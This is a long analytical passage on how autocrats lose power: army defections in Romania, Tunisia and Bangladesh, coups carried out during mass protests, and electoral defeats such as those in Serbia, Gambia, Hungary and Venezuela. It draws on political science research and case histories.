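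Most criticism of this work concerns its better-known claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the book's main results and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was, on average, enough to overturn them. Such campaigns are probably missing from the data, since a peaceful movement that collapses early attracts little attention. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argue that the book misreported some results and that the data do not support a strong advantage for nonviolence.

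Chenoweth and Stephan now supply an erratum and corrected tables, dated April 2026, for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They call the evidence "surprisingly strong" in the title of an August 2026 working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*.

The missing failed campaigns probably undermine the finding on defection less. A mass mutiny is hard to overlook, so most of the missing campaigns probably failed without one. Adding them would strengthen the association between defection and success but lower the overall success rate.

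Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* finds that this rate has declined since 2001, and *Nonviolent Action Lab*, from Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed. Uprisings can account for a larger share of autocrats' exits, as they did after the Cold War, even as a typical uprising becomes less likely to succeed.

### Romania, December 1989

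Romania's army fired on protesters for several days before it abandoned Ceaușescu. The unrest began in Timișoara, where people gathered to stop the eviction of László Tőkés, an ethnic Hungarian pastor. On 17 December Ceaușescu berated his defence minister, Vasile Milea, and his security chiefs for sending out troops without live ammunition, and ordered them to shoot. They accepted the order, and that evening soldiers and other forces killed dozens of people.

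On 20 December strikers filled the centre of Timișoara, and commanders there pulled their troops back to barracks. On 21 December the crowd at Ceaușescu's rally in Bucharest turned on him, but forces there still obeyed him and killed about fifty people that night.

Milea died of a gunshot wound the next morning. State media called him a traitor who had killed himself, while many soldiers believed Ceaușescu had ordered his murder for refusing to shoot. A later investigation concluded that he had shot himself. Milea's replacement, General Victor Stănculescu, ordered troops in the capital back to barracks instead of using them to protect the party headquarters. Protesters broke in, and shortly after noon on 22 December Ceaușescu fled from the roof by helicopter.

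Stănculescu was an unlikely defender of the public, since he had helped to direct the repression in Timișoara, and a Romanian court later convicted him for it. Men who had obeyed an order to kill refused to defend the ruler five days later, when he looked likely to fall.

The survey of endgames also codes Romania inconsistently. Croissant and colleagues say they code the military's initial reaction, yet they list Romania as a loyalty shift. They list Mali in 1991 as repression, although events there followed a similar order, with soldiers shooting demonstrators before officers arrested President Moussa Traoré. If Romania also counts as repression, 13 of the 20 rulers whose armies used repression fell within a year.

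### Tunisia, January 2011

The best-known account of Ben Ali's fall is disputed. In that account, he ordered the army to fire on protesters and General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, refused. Yassine Ayari, a Tunisian blogger, later said he had invented the story, and officers and officials have denied that Ben Ali gave such an order.

The events of the last two days fit the denials better. Police had shot dozens of protesters in towns such as Kasserine and Thala, and the army had sent troops into the streets, where soldiers in some places shielded demonstrators from the police. On 13 January Ben Ali promised on television not to seek another term and told the security forces to stop using live ammunition. He could still have given the army an earlier order, but he was publicly retreating before he left.

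On 14 January a huge crowd gathered outside the interior ministry in Tunis. Samir Tarhouni, who commanded the police anti-terrorism unit, took his men to the airport without orders and stopped relatives of the president's wife from leaving. That evening Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia, and the plane returned without him. He later said that Ali Seriati, the head of his presidential guard, had persuaded him to take his family to safety, and that he had meant to come back.

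The clearest act of disobedience thus came from a police commander, and the army may have contributed only by not fighting for Ben Ali. But Croissant and colleagues define a loyalty shift as the military declining to use large-scale force despite the ruler's order or request. If Ben Ali never asked for such force, Tunisia does not meet their definition, although they treat it as a leading example.

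### Bangladesh, August 2024

Students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Police, paramilitaries and supporters of the ruling party attacked them. Sheikh Hasina's government imposed a curfew on the night of 19 July, sent in the army and authorised soldiers to shoot people who broke it. UN investigators estimate that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by security forces.

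By 3 August the protesters were demanding that Hasina resign. The army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his officers that day, and they told him they were uneasy about firing on civilians. More than ninety people died in clashes on 4 August. That night Waker and his generals decided that troops would not shoot to enforce a new curfew, according to officers who spoke to reporters, and he informed Hasina's office. The next day soldiers let crowds march into the centre of Dhaka, and Hasina flew to India in the early afternoon.

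This case fits the claim about defection best of the three, because the generals refused a specific task before the ruler left. But police in parts of Dhaka were still shooting protesters that day, so Hasina lost the army while she still had other enforcers.

The generals depended on Hasina less than Assad's officers depended on him. Waker was related to her by marriage, and she had appointed him only weeks earlier, but he could expect the army to survive her fall. The army also earned money and prestige from UN peacekeeping. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, later said his office had warned the army that it might lose this role if it joined the repression. The army said it knew of no such direct warning.

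### Whether uprisings win only when troops defect

*The Dictator's Endgame*, the German research institute GIGA's page on the project behind the survey, states that the military determines the outcome of peaceful mass protests. This follows partly from how the project selects cases. An endgame begins once the police have failed and the ruler needs military force, or the threat of it, to survive. This definition almost guarantees that he will fall if the army refuses to help.

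The definition of "defect" also matters. Croissant and colleagues count the East German and Czechoslovak armies as having shifted their loyalty in 1989 because they stayed in barracks, while Stephan and Chenoweth cite that year's revolutions as successes without security-force defection. Under the looser definition, any uprising that wins without a massacre can count as a case of defection, and the claim about defection means little more than that the army did not crush the uprisings that won.

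A ruler can fall even if his army represses protesters, so the claim fails as a general rule. Of the 31 rulers who fell in the survey, 12 did so after military repression. In the claim's defense, some of those armies split later. Soldiers mutinied against Marcos Pérez Jiménez in Venezuela in 1958, and parts of the Libyan and Yemeni armies joined the opposition in 2011. But in Poland in 1970, Gomułka's Politburo colleagues removed him after the troops had obeyed orders. In Thailand in 1992, the army cracked down hard on protesters, and General Suchinda Kraprayoon resigned as prime minister only after the king intervened.

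The Shah left Iran in January 1979 while his high command was still loyal. His generals declared the army neutral almost four weeks later, on 11 February. Their defection helped bring down the government he had left behind, but it came too late to have caused his departure.

Rulers have also stayed in power when some of their soldiers refused orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, his troops went in under other officers, and a court-martial sent him to prison. In Syria, thousands of soldiers deserted from 2011 onwards, but the elite units remained loyal and Assad kept power for another thirteen years. Refusals by individuals are much less dangerous to a ruler than a refusal by the high command, because he can replace a soldier or a unit as long as others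 will take over.

Defection by the military as an institution makes a ruler much less likely to survive in office. In the survey, 37% of rulers whose armies repressed were still in office a year later, compared with 10% of those whose armies shifted loyalty or took power. Some of that gap probably exists because generals sided with whoever they expected to win, so keeping the army's loyalty would not have saved every ruler who lost it.

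## Coups that take place during mass protest

When generals depose a dictator during mass protests, a researcher who must record a single cause can reasonably choose either a coup or an uprising. Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, call this an endgame coup, a military coup carried out during an uprising that threatens the ruler's survival. Some of the removals that Svolik attributes to insiders are endgame coups. If the generals would not have acted without the protests, these cases are weaker evidence that a dictator has most to fear from the people around him.

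### Twenty-two endgame coups

Koehler and Albrecht treat an uprising as an endgame if it meets four criteria. More than 50,000 people, or 3% of the population, take part. The protests last at least a week, unless the ruler resigns or violently suppresses them sooner. They involve more than one social group, so a movement confined to one tribe, class or religious community does not count. They target the ruler of a sovereign, nondemocratic state. Koehler and Albrecht found 77 endgames between 1945 and 2014, almost twice the 40 in the narrower survey by Croissant and colleagues.

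The military carried out a coup in 22 of the 77 cases (29%), and all 22 succeeded. This probably overstates how often plotters succeed, because the count excludes conspiracies that collapse before any troops move. In the Philippines in February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos discovered a planned coup, the plotters took refuge in two military camps, and the crowds who came out to protect them helped force him from power.

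| Average | Endgame coups | Other coups |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's time in office | 10.5 years | 5.2 years |
| Time since the last coup | 12.9 years | 6 years |
| Size of the armed forces | 214,000 | 56,000 |
| Share of armies with conscription | 71% | 52% |

Rulers who fell to endgame coups had been in office about twice as long as those who fell to other coups, and their armies were almost four times as large. Both differences should make plotting harder, because a ruler who has lasted ten years has had time to weaken his rivals, and a larger army has more commanders who must agree. Military spending hardly differed, so these plotters do not seem to have had stronger grievances about money.

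Koehler and Albrecht concede that this comparison cannot explain why generals turn on a ruler during an uprising. Mass uprisings tend to break out against long-established dictators, so anyone who falls during one is likely to have ruled for a long time. Comparing the 22 coups with the 55 endgames without a coup would be more informative.

### Removing the ruler to save the regime

Senior officers led 18 of the 22 coups, and Koehler and Albrecht argue that these officers sacrificed the ruler to save the regime. When a ruler has taken precautions against coups, a general takes a risk whenever he sounds out another general in private. During an uprising, however, the security chiefs meet constantly to manage the crisis. They learn how far the protests have spread, what foreign governments want and whether their own men would obey an order to fire.

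Generals also have more to protect than captains. They owe their influence and much of their wealth to the existing system, and they could lose both in a revolution. Ordering troops to shoot could split the army. Deposing the ruler avoids giving that order, meets the protesters' main demand, and leaves the generals in control of the state. Koehler and Albrecht call such coups "rollback coups" because they are meant to stop a change of ruler from becoming a change of regime.

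Lower-ranking officers led the other four coups, in Turkey in 1960, Ethiopia in 1974, El Salvador in 1979 and Burkina Faso in 2014. Ethiopia fits the argument well because the officers who deposed Haile Selassie later abolished the monarchy. Albrecht and colleagues likewise find that coups from above help preserve an autocratic regime, while successful coups from below can break it.

The evidence from rank is weaker than it looks. Senior officers led 82% of endgame coups, which Koehler and Albrecht compare with the 42% they led of all coup attempts since 1950. But every endgame coup in the study succeeded, and senior officers succeed far more often than junior ones. Among all successful coups, senior officers led 66% (156 of 236). With only 22 endgame coups, the gap between 66% and 82% could be due to chance.

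Plotters' rank also doesn't reliably indicate what they intend. IGCC's *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup* reports that democratic reform is more likely when a coup coincides with popular mobilisation. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that such coups usually preserve the old order.

### What plotters learn from a crowd

Generals who want to remove the ruler still have to coordinate, and Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model how a protest helps them do so. Nobody knows for certain how well the ruler could withstand a challenge, but each citizen has some private information, perhaps from a relative in the police. Citizens protest if they think the ruler is weak and expect enough others to come. The size of the crowd therefore combines thousands of private judgements into a signal that every member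 of the elite can see.

A general can take a large turnout as a sign that the ruler is weak and that the other generals, who have seen the same crowd, now think so too. A secret intelligence report might persuade him that the ruler is weak, but he could not be sure that his colleagues had read it. Casper and Tyson conclude that elites "overreact" to protest, giving it more weight than what it reveals about the ruler alone would justify. A general who privately thinks the ruler could survive may join a coup because he expects everyone else to join.

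In the earlier example of ten army units, a colonel's rebellion stalled at three because every remaining commander would join only after at least four units had rebelled. Suppose the sight of a huge crowd lowers each commander's requirement by just one unit. The two who needed four now need three, so they join and bring the total to five. The rest then follow, until all ten units are in revolt.

Protests send a clearer signal where the press is free, because citizens can better judge whether others will join. Casper and Tyson found in cross-national data that protests raise the risk of a coup more in countries with free media. The Journalist's Resource, a digest of academic research, quotes their estimate that the change in this effect is almost four times bigger when a partially free press becomes fully free. Few dictatorships have a fully free press, so few dictators seem to face the effect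 at its strongest.

Casper and Tyson use Libya's closed media to explain why Gaddafi did not face a coup in 2011. Sudan's press was also heavily restricted in 2019, but its generals could see the crowd camped outside their headquarters. Free media can also protect a ruler. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* presents a model in which informed citizens may protest to restore a leader ousted in a palace coup, much as Erdoğan's supporters came out for him in 2016.

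Dorsch and Maarek (2015), in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, assume that elites can coordinate and ask why unrest would make them want to. In their model, every ruler extracts money from the economy for the elite, but a bad ruler does more damage in doing so. Citizens cannot tell whether their ruler is a bad one. Hard times make them more suspicious, and they revolt if they become suspicious enough. The elite can prevent a revolt by replacing the ruler with another of its members, with whom citizens have had no bad experience.

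Suppose half of all potential rulers are good, and a slump is three times as likely under a bad ruler as under a good one. After a slump, citizens put the chance that their ruler is good at 25%. If they revolt whenever that chance falls below 40%, the elite can prevent a revolt by replacing him in a coup, since an unknown successor has a 50% chance of being good. If citizens would revolt even at 50%, a coup would not prevent the revolt, so the elite leaves him in place.

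On this account, coups can be common because elites fear the public. Dorsch and Maarek calculate from Archigos that elite-led coups made up 75% of irregular changes of leader in autocracies between 1875 and 2004, excluding foreign interventions. Some of those plotters may have acted to prevent a revolt. If so, the public helped bring down the ruler even though his exit is recorded as an elite-led coup.

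### Whether protest makes coups more likely

Dorsch and Maarek found that coups in sub-Saharan Africa were more likely when popular unrest was more intense. Because a failing economy could cause both, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence unrest but should affect coups only through it. They conclude that unrest helps cause coups. Johnson and Thyne argue in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* that unrest also makes coups more likely because foreign governments are less likely to punish plotters who remove an unpopular ruler. They expect protests to matter most when they are peaceful or near the capital.

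Soldiers who see protesters as enemies may respond differently. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, studied countries fighting insurgencies between 1950 and 2005, where officers often suspected rebels of being behind any public dissent. Strikes were clearly linked to coup attempts, but demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks were not. As the number of strikes rose from none to five a year, the estimated yearly risk of an attempt rose from 6.7% to 46%, although the margin of error for the higher figure runs from 13% to 81%. Gläßel and colleagues argue that strikes alarm both business owners and officers and give them a common interest in a coup, as in Argentina before the military takeover of 1976.

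In yearly data, a demonstration in December can appear to have contributed to a coup in March of the same year. Gläßel and colleagues used dated events from 1990 to 2017 and found that strikes increased in the weeks before coup attempts, whereas demonstrations were more often a reaction to them. Some of the apparent effect of demonstrations on coups may therefore arise because coup attempts lead to demonstrations.

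In countries without an insurgency, all four kinds of unrest were modestly associated with coup attempts. Protest probably raises the risk of a coup in peacetime, though by less than a simple comparison of years suggests. The soldiers who respond to it may want to suppress the protesters rather than help them.

### Egypt, Burkina Faso, Sudan and Madagascar

In each of these countries, it helps to ask what would have happened to the ruler if the crowd had stayed home, or if the officers had stayed loyal.

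Egypt's generals had served Hosni Mubarak for almost thirty years before the protests of 2011. Many did not want his son Gamal, a civilian, to succeed him, but nothing suggests that they would have removed Mubarak that February without the protests. The protests began on 25 January and overwhelmed the police within four days. On 10 February the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces met without Mubarak and announced that it would stay in session. That night he refused on television to resign, and the next day his vice-president announced that Mubarak had handed power to the council.

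Mubarak's exit seems to have needed both the crowd and the officers. Without the officers, he might have held on for some time, since the crowd could not safely force him out of a guarded palace. Koehler and Albrecht list his fall as a coup, while *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* attributes it to a nonviolent popular revolt.

Officers played a larger part in Egypt in 2013. Mohamed Morsi had won a presidential election the year before, so he was not clearly a dictator. On 30 June, enormous crowds demanded that he resign. The army gave him 48 hours to resolve the crisis, and on 3 July the defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, announced Morsi's removal. Without the officers, Morsi would probably have stayed in office, because he had a large organised following and refused to resign.

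Without the protests, el-Sisi would have had no public justification for the takeover, though he might still have had a motive. Leaked recordings later suggested that senior officers had access to a bank account belonging to Tamarod, the movement behind the protests, and that the United Arab Emirates had helped fund the movement. Supporters of the takeover had a reason to call it an uprising because US law cut off most aid after a coup against an elected leader, according to The Journalist's Resource.

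Burkina Faso in 2014 comes closest to a popular uprising. Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled since 1987, wanted parliament to change the constitution so that he could run again. On 30 October protesters stormed the parliament and set it on fire, and the next day he resigned and fled. General Honoré Traoré, the head of the armed forces, then declared himself head of state. Within a day Isaac Zida, the deputy commander of the presidential guard, had taken power from him. Strictly speaking, Zida's coup was against Traoré, because Compaoré had already resigned.

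Koehler and Albrecht argue that Zida and his fellow officers could act quickly because soldiers, including the presidential guard, had mutinied several times in 2011, which served as a test run. Compaoré survived those mutinies, so the guard would probably not have removed him in 2014 without the crowd. If the guard and the army had been willing to fight for him, he might have survived again, but with many more deaths.

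In Sudan, nearly four months of protest had not removed Omar al-Bashir from power when demonstrators began a sit-in outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum on 6 April 2019. Security agents tried to break it up, and some soldiers fired back to protect the protesters. On 11 April the defence minister, Ahmed Awad Ibn Auf, announced that the army had arrested Bashir.

Bashir had ruled for thirty years and had set rival forces against one another, but the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces abandoned him together. Casper and Tyson would predict roughly this, since commanders who had little reason to trust one another could all see the same sit-in. Without the sit-in, the generals might eventually have removed him over the failing economy, but they had put up with it until then. If they had not turned on him, the sit-in might have ended in a massacre, as it did that June under the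 generals who replaced him.

In Madagascar, soldiers sided with protesters before taking power. Protests over water and electricity cuts began on 25 September 2025, and President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government to try to calm them. On 11 October members of CAPSAT, an army unit that had helped him to power in 2009, urged soldiers to refuse orders to shoot and joined the protesters. Rajoelina fled. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina, a CAPSAT officer, announced that the military was taking over.

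Randrianirina may have wanted to act earlier, since the authorities had jailed him in 2023 over an alleged plot. The protests gave him a new opportunity. But more than two weeks of protest had not removed Rajoelina, who left only after CAPSAT joined the protesters.

### How much the classification matters

The simplest way to test the unclear boundary between insider removals and popular exits is to move all 22 endgame coups from Svolik's 205 insider removals to his 62 exits through popular uprisings or public pressure to democratise.

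| Endgame coups moved | Insider removals | Exits with mass pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 (68%) | 62 (20%) |
| All 22 | 183 (60%) | 84 (28%) |
| 18, leaving out Romania and three cases after 2008 | 187 (62%) | 80 (26%) |
| 14, also leaving out four hybrid regimes | 191 (63%) | 76 (25%) |

Moving all 22 is a rough illustration, because some of them were not among the 205. Svolik's data end in 2008, before the two Egyptian coups and the one in Burkina Faso, and he already counts Romania in 1989 as an uprising. Koehler and Albrecht also include four coups in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features: Pakistan in 1977, Turkey in 1971 and 1980, and Thailand in 2006. Svolik may not count the leaders of those regimes as dictators.

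Other cases are hard to match by name. Koehler and Albrecht list René Barrientos as the ruler removed in Bolivia in 1964, but he led that coup, which overthrew President Víctor Paz Estenssoro. They list Ne Win for Myanmar in 1988, although he had resigned as party leader two months before the coup.

Koehler and Albrecht also give figures that avoid the mismatch of periods. Using Archigos, they count 257 irregular exits of authoritarian leaders between 1945 and 2015, of which 172 (67%) were military coups. Only 17 of these were endgame coups, and leaving them out of the coup count lowers the share to 60%. The effect is about the same as in Svolik's data.

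Smaller protests could matter more. An uprising with 30,000 participants falls below the threshold in most countries, but it may still persuade a general to act. News reports from Madagascar generally described crowds of thousands, so even that case might not qualify as an endgame. Insider removals would fall below half of Svolik's 303 exits if 54 of the 205, or about one in four, were reclassified as exits with mass pressure. Exits with mass pressure would outnumber insider removals if 72, or about one in three, were reclassified. Nobody has checked all 205 for smaller protests, so neither outcome can be ruled out.

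Moving a case from one group to the other also leaves its explanation incomplete. Mubarak and Bashir each fell because a crowd and a group of officers acted within days of each other, so crediting only the crowd is no more accurate than crediting only the officers. If the endgame coups counted in both groups, the insiders' share would stay at 68%, and the public would have taken part in up to 28% of exits.

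## Electoral defeat in competitive authoritarian regimes

Some autocrats leave office because they lose an election, without a coup or popular uprising. Such defeats are rare, and Svolik's two-thirds figure excludes them, but they raise the possibility that voters can restrain a ruler even when his allies and soldiers remain loyal.

### Which regimes count

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call a civilian regime competitive authoritarian if elections are the main way to gain power but the incumbent abuses the state so much that his opponents compete at a serious disadvantage. Opposition parties can campaign openly and sometimes win, but they have less money and little time on television, and prosecutors and tax inspectors harass them.

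A closed dictatorship such as China's allows no opposition party to compete for national office, so its ruler cannot lose an election. Levitsky and Way also exclude regimes whose multiparty elections are a façade because the government bars every serious candidate or invents the results. At the other extreme, some democracies have an elected leader who attacks the courts or the press but still faces a broadly fair election, as Jair Bolsonaro did in Brazil in 2022.

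Much of the disagreement over how often autocrats lose elections is about where to draw the line between competitive authoritarian regimes and eroding democracies. Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who governed from 2010 until he lost the April 2026 election, is a borderline case. Kelemen's *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (2026) and Végh's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) both use the term "electoral autocracy" in their titles. Madlovics and Magyar write in *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State* (2026) that political scientists had long classified Orbán's Hungary as authoritarian. But Corrales and Stokes, in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (2026), list him among leaders who left office before completing a transition to authoritarianism. These scholars broadly agree on what Orbán did to Hungary's institutions but differ on whether it was enough to make the country an autocracy.

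### How often incumbents lose

Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which either a leader who was eroding democracy or that leader's party sought re-election. The incumbents lost 30 of them (29%). They lost 22 of 54 elections (41%) in countries that were still democracies and 8 of 51 (16%) in autocracies.

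Leaders who succeed in turning a democracy into an autocracy may have been more popular or more skilful from the start, so the gap does not measure how much a tilted contest protects a ruler. If the 16% risk of losing stayed the same at each election, a ruler who stood four times would still have about an even chance of losing at least once.

Hern and Jacob also looked at whether voters punish visible repression, such as jailing opposition leaders, more than subtle measures, such as packing a court. Visible repression was associated with a higher chance of defeat, mainly in democracies. But each estimate relates defeat to a single factor, so the pattern may partly reflect incumbents who jailed their opponents because they already expected to lose.

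Corrales and Stokes are more optimistic about elections. They identified 27 episodes of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office before the country became fully authoritarian, and in most of those the successor stopped or reversed the erosion. Six leaders lost a bid for re-election, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia, and turnout surged in all six. Another six left because of term limits. Corrales and Stokes conclude that voters matter more than anyone else in deciding whether such leaders stay.

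These figures are better evidence about threatened democracies than about dictatorships. The twenty departures exclude Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose leaders did complete the transition and have not been removed by elections. The six defeats are 22% of all 27 episodes. Most researchers would also call the United States, Poland, Brazil and Botswana democracies at the time of the defeats, so a competitive authoritarian ruler lost only in Hungary and perhaps Zambia.

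### Why rulers hold elections they might lose

Elections are dangerous for autocracies even when the ruler wins. In *Autocratic Elections*, Knutsen, Nygård and Wig (2017) studied 259 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2008, using Geddes and colleagues' data on when regimes broke down. Only 10% of the years studied had an election for the executive, but 35% of the 199 breakdowns happened in those years. Regimes broke down in about 18% of election years and under 4% of other years. After allowing for income, economic growth, the size of the army and other differences, they estimated that the risk of breakdown was five times as high in an election year as five years later.

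Not all of these breakdowns were defeats at the polls, because an election can also lead to an uprising or a coup. It gives opponents a date to organise around, and a large opposition vote or obvious fraud shows everyone how unpopular the ruler is. In Guatemala in March 1982, the military government's candidate won the presidential election, opponents alleged fraud, and officers overthrew President Romeo Lucas García within weeks. But his choice of candidate may already have split the army, so a coup might have come anyway.

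Weak regimes may also be more likely to hold elections, as Argentina's generals did when they gave up power after the Falklands War. To check for this, Knutsen and colleagues excluded breakdowns in which the incumbent had not stood, and found that elections still put regimes in short-term danger. The danger also remained when they used the spread of elections in other countries to isolate the effect of outside pressure to hold one.

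Rulers accept this danger partly because elections help them govern. The results show where the opposition is strong, so the ruler can direct spending or repression there. A campaign gives party workers, officials and police practice in working together. A wide margin of victory shows potential plotters that the ruler has many supporters. Seats in parliament give some opponents a reason to cooperate. Holding elections can also bring foreign aid and recognition, which a ruler may lose if he stops.

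The evidence that elections make regimes safer in the long run is weaker. In many but not all of Knutsen and colleagues' models, regimes that survived an election were less likely to break down some years later. By one estimate, this benefit outweighed the short-term danger only after about six years, by which time many rulers have to face another election. A long record of elections may help more than any single one, since regimes that had held more elections broke down less often, even in models that controlled for the regime's age.

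Rulers also miscalculate. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, used histories, memoirs, newspapers and other sources to study 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. He asked whether the incumbents chose democracy or made mistakes while trying to keep power. He counted a choice as a mistake if another feasible option had better prospects, even if the ruler could not have known it. Mistakes probably contributed to 67% to 85% of the episodes, depending on which of eight definitions of democratisation he used. Deliberate choice accounted for 14% to 31%.

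Mishandled elections and referendums contributed to 19% to 27% of the episodes. Augusto Pinochet was certain that Chileans would vote in 1988 to extend his rule. His advisers had seen a fraudulent election disgrace Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, so they tried to make fraud impossible, and Pinochet lost. In Nicaragua in 1990, polls showed Daniel Ortega so far ahead that he was writing his acceptance speech when voting ended, but he lost too. Other rulers cheated too openly. In Guatemala's 1944 congressional election, government candidates received about 4,000 more votes than people had cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator.

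Repression probably makes overconfidence more common, because people who fear a ruler are less likely to tell his pollsters and officials what they think.

Treisman studied only episodes that ended in democratisation, so his figures do not show how often rulers survive risky elections. Mexico's ruling party, for example, held elections for some seventy years before it lost the presidency in 2000. Judging what a ruler should have done is also easier in hindsight. A research assistant who recoded 14 episodes without seeing Treisman's results agreed with him on most of them, but used the same sources, and historians wrote many of these after they knew the outcome.

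### From a united opposition to a published result

Serbia in 2000, Gambia in 2016 and Hungary in 2026 show what has to happen for an election to remove a ruler. Levitsky and Way count Slobodan Milošević, who had dominated Serbia since the late 1980s, as an autocrat and include his regime among their competitive authoritarian cases. Yahya Jammeh, who seized power in Gambia in a 1994 coup and jailed opponents throughout his rule, is the clearest dictator of the three. Hungary's Viktor Orbán counts only if the term covers elected leaders who tilt later elections without banning or jailing their main rivals.

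The opposition usually has to unite to defeat the ruler. If 55% of voters want the ruler to go but split evenly between two challengers, a ruler with 45% wins under plurality rule. In Gambia, seven parties backed Adama Barrow, who received 43% of the vote against Jammeh's 40%. A third candidate took the remaining 17%, and Jammeh would have won if the opposition vote had been slightly more divided. In Serbia, eighteen parties agreed on Vojislav Koštunica, a nationalist whom Milošević could not easily portray as a Western puppet.

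Hungary's opposition united behind Péter Magyar, who had left Orbán's ruling party, Fidesz, after about twenty years as a member. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026) argues that those years taught him how Fidesz rigged elections. Some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters while some urban ones had 90,000, and loyal village mayors bought votes or threatened to withhold benefits. The system also gave the largest party far more than its share of seats, and Kelemen points out that Orbán had assumed the largest party would always be Fidesz.

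Earlier opposition coalitions had rarely campaigned outside the big cities. Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside. Folsz (2026), in *How Civil Society Defeated Orbán*, credits more than 2,500 local groups, called Tisza Islands after his party, with giving him a nationwide campaign organisation. With nearly all ballots counted, Tisza had 53.6% of the vote to Fidesz's 37.8% (RFE/RL, *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*). The final count gave Tisza 141 of 199 seats, or 71% (ECPS, *Explaining Hungary's Paradox*).

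Before the vote, the regime used the state apparatus against Magyar, its main rival, but could not fully control its own officials. Scheppele says that the security services infiltrated his campaign and that a loyal prosecutor tried to charge him over a minor incident. The European Parliament, of which he was a member, refused to lift his immunity. Laczó (2026) mentions leaks and "courageous defecting officers" in the final weeks.

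Next, someone has to count the votes and publish the result. A ruler who wants to falsify the result needs the help of many polling officials, or has to change the total afterwards. The opposition can detect a changed total if it has copies of the local counts. In Serbia, party representatives and independent monitors collected results from polling stations and concluded that Koštunica had won outright in September 2000. The electoral commission gave him just under 49% and ordered a second round. In Gambia, officials counted the votes at polling stations in front of the candidates' agents, and the commission announced that Jammeh had lost.

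A three-point defeat, as in Gambia, also takes far less fraud to hide than a sixteen-point defeat, as in Hungary. Officers can also seize power before the results come out, as they did in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025.

### Conceding defeat

A ruler who loses an election can still refuse to leave office. Suppose he gains 10 if he defies the result and succeeds, and loses 20 if he tries and fails, the same payoffs as the ally who considered rebelling. If he would lose only 2 by conceding, he defies the result only when his chance of success is above 60%. If conceding means prison and a loss of 8, the threshold falls to 40%. His chance of success depends mostly on whether officials and enforcers will keep obeying him.

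Orbán conceded on election night, earlier than Laczó had expected. Many people had feared that he might declare a state of emergency instead. He lost relatively little by conceding, since he still led a party that more than a third of voters had supported. Defying the result would have harmed him more. The European Union had already suspended some of Hungary's funding, and Kelemen argues that the suspension had begun to unravel the patronage network on which the regime relied.

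Jammeh conceded on television on 2 December 2016, the day after the vote. On 7 December a leading member of Barrow's coalition said the new government would prosecute him, and two days later he rejected the result. The threat of prosecution made leaving office riskier for him, though he may have had other reasons for rejecting the result. Soldiers occupied the electoral commission's offices, and the army chief, General Ousman Badjie, who had at first recognised Barrow, went back to supporting Jammeh.

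West African governments then increased the pressure on Jammeh to leave. They recognised Barrow, who took the oath of office in Senegal on 19 January 2017, and sent troops across the border. Jammeh had lost the election, but he flew into exile only on 21 January, after the troops had arrived and Badjie had said his men would not fight them.

In Serbia, a crowd and the security forces settled the dispute. Coal miners went on strike, and on 5 October 2000 hundreds of thousands of people converged on Belgrade, where some stormed the parliament and the state broadcaster. Police used tear gas but did not fire on the crowd on any large scale, and the army stayed out. Zoran Đinđić, an opposition leader, later said he had met the commander of a feared special police unit the night before, and that the commander had promised his men would not intervene. Milošević conceded the next day. His exit could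 count as either an electoral defeat or a popular uprising.

Insiders can also block a ruler who wants to ignore a vote. Other members of Chile's junta said Pinochet demanded a state of emergency after losing the 1988 plebiscite, and that they refused because they blamed him for the crisis. He remained president until 1990 and negotiated protections for the military, but he could not extend his rule further.

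### Whether voters are a separate check

Venezuela's 2024 presidential election is strong evidence that electoral defeat is not a check independent of elites and soldiers, since a ruler who loses can stay if they stand by him. The opposition united behind Edmundo González and published copies of tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed him winning by about two to one. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without releasing detailed results. The military high command backed him, security forces arrested about two thousand people, and González fled abroad. Maduro kept power until US forces seized him in January 2026.

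Venezuela's opposition had a much larger lead than Serbia's, and its evidence of victory was at least as good. The main difference was that Maduro's enforcers kept defending him and Milošević's did not.

| Ruler | Response to defeat | What insiders and enforcers did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinochet, 1988 | Reportedly sought emergency powers | The junta refused | Left the presidency in 1990 |
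| Milošević, 2000 | Insisted on a second round | Police and army did not defend him | Conceded after a mass protest |
| Jammeh, 2016 | Conceded, then rejected the result | The army declined to fight foreign troops | Went into exile |
| Maduro, 2024 | Claimed victory | The military supported him | Stayed in office |
| Orbán, 2026 | Conceded on election night | No known order to keep him in power | Left office |

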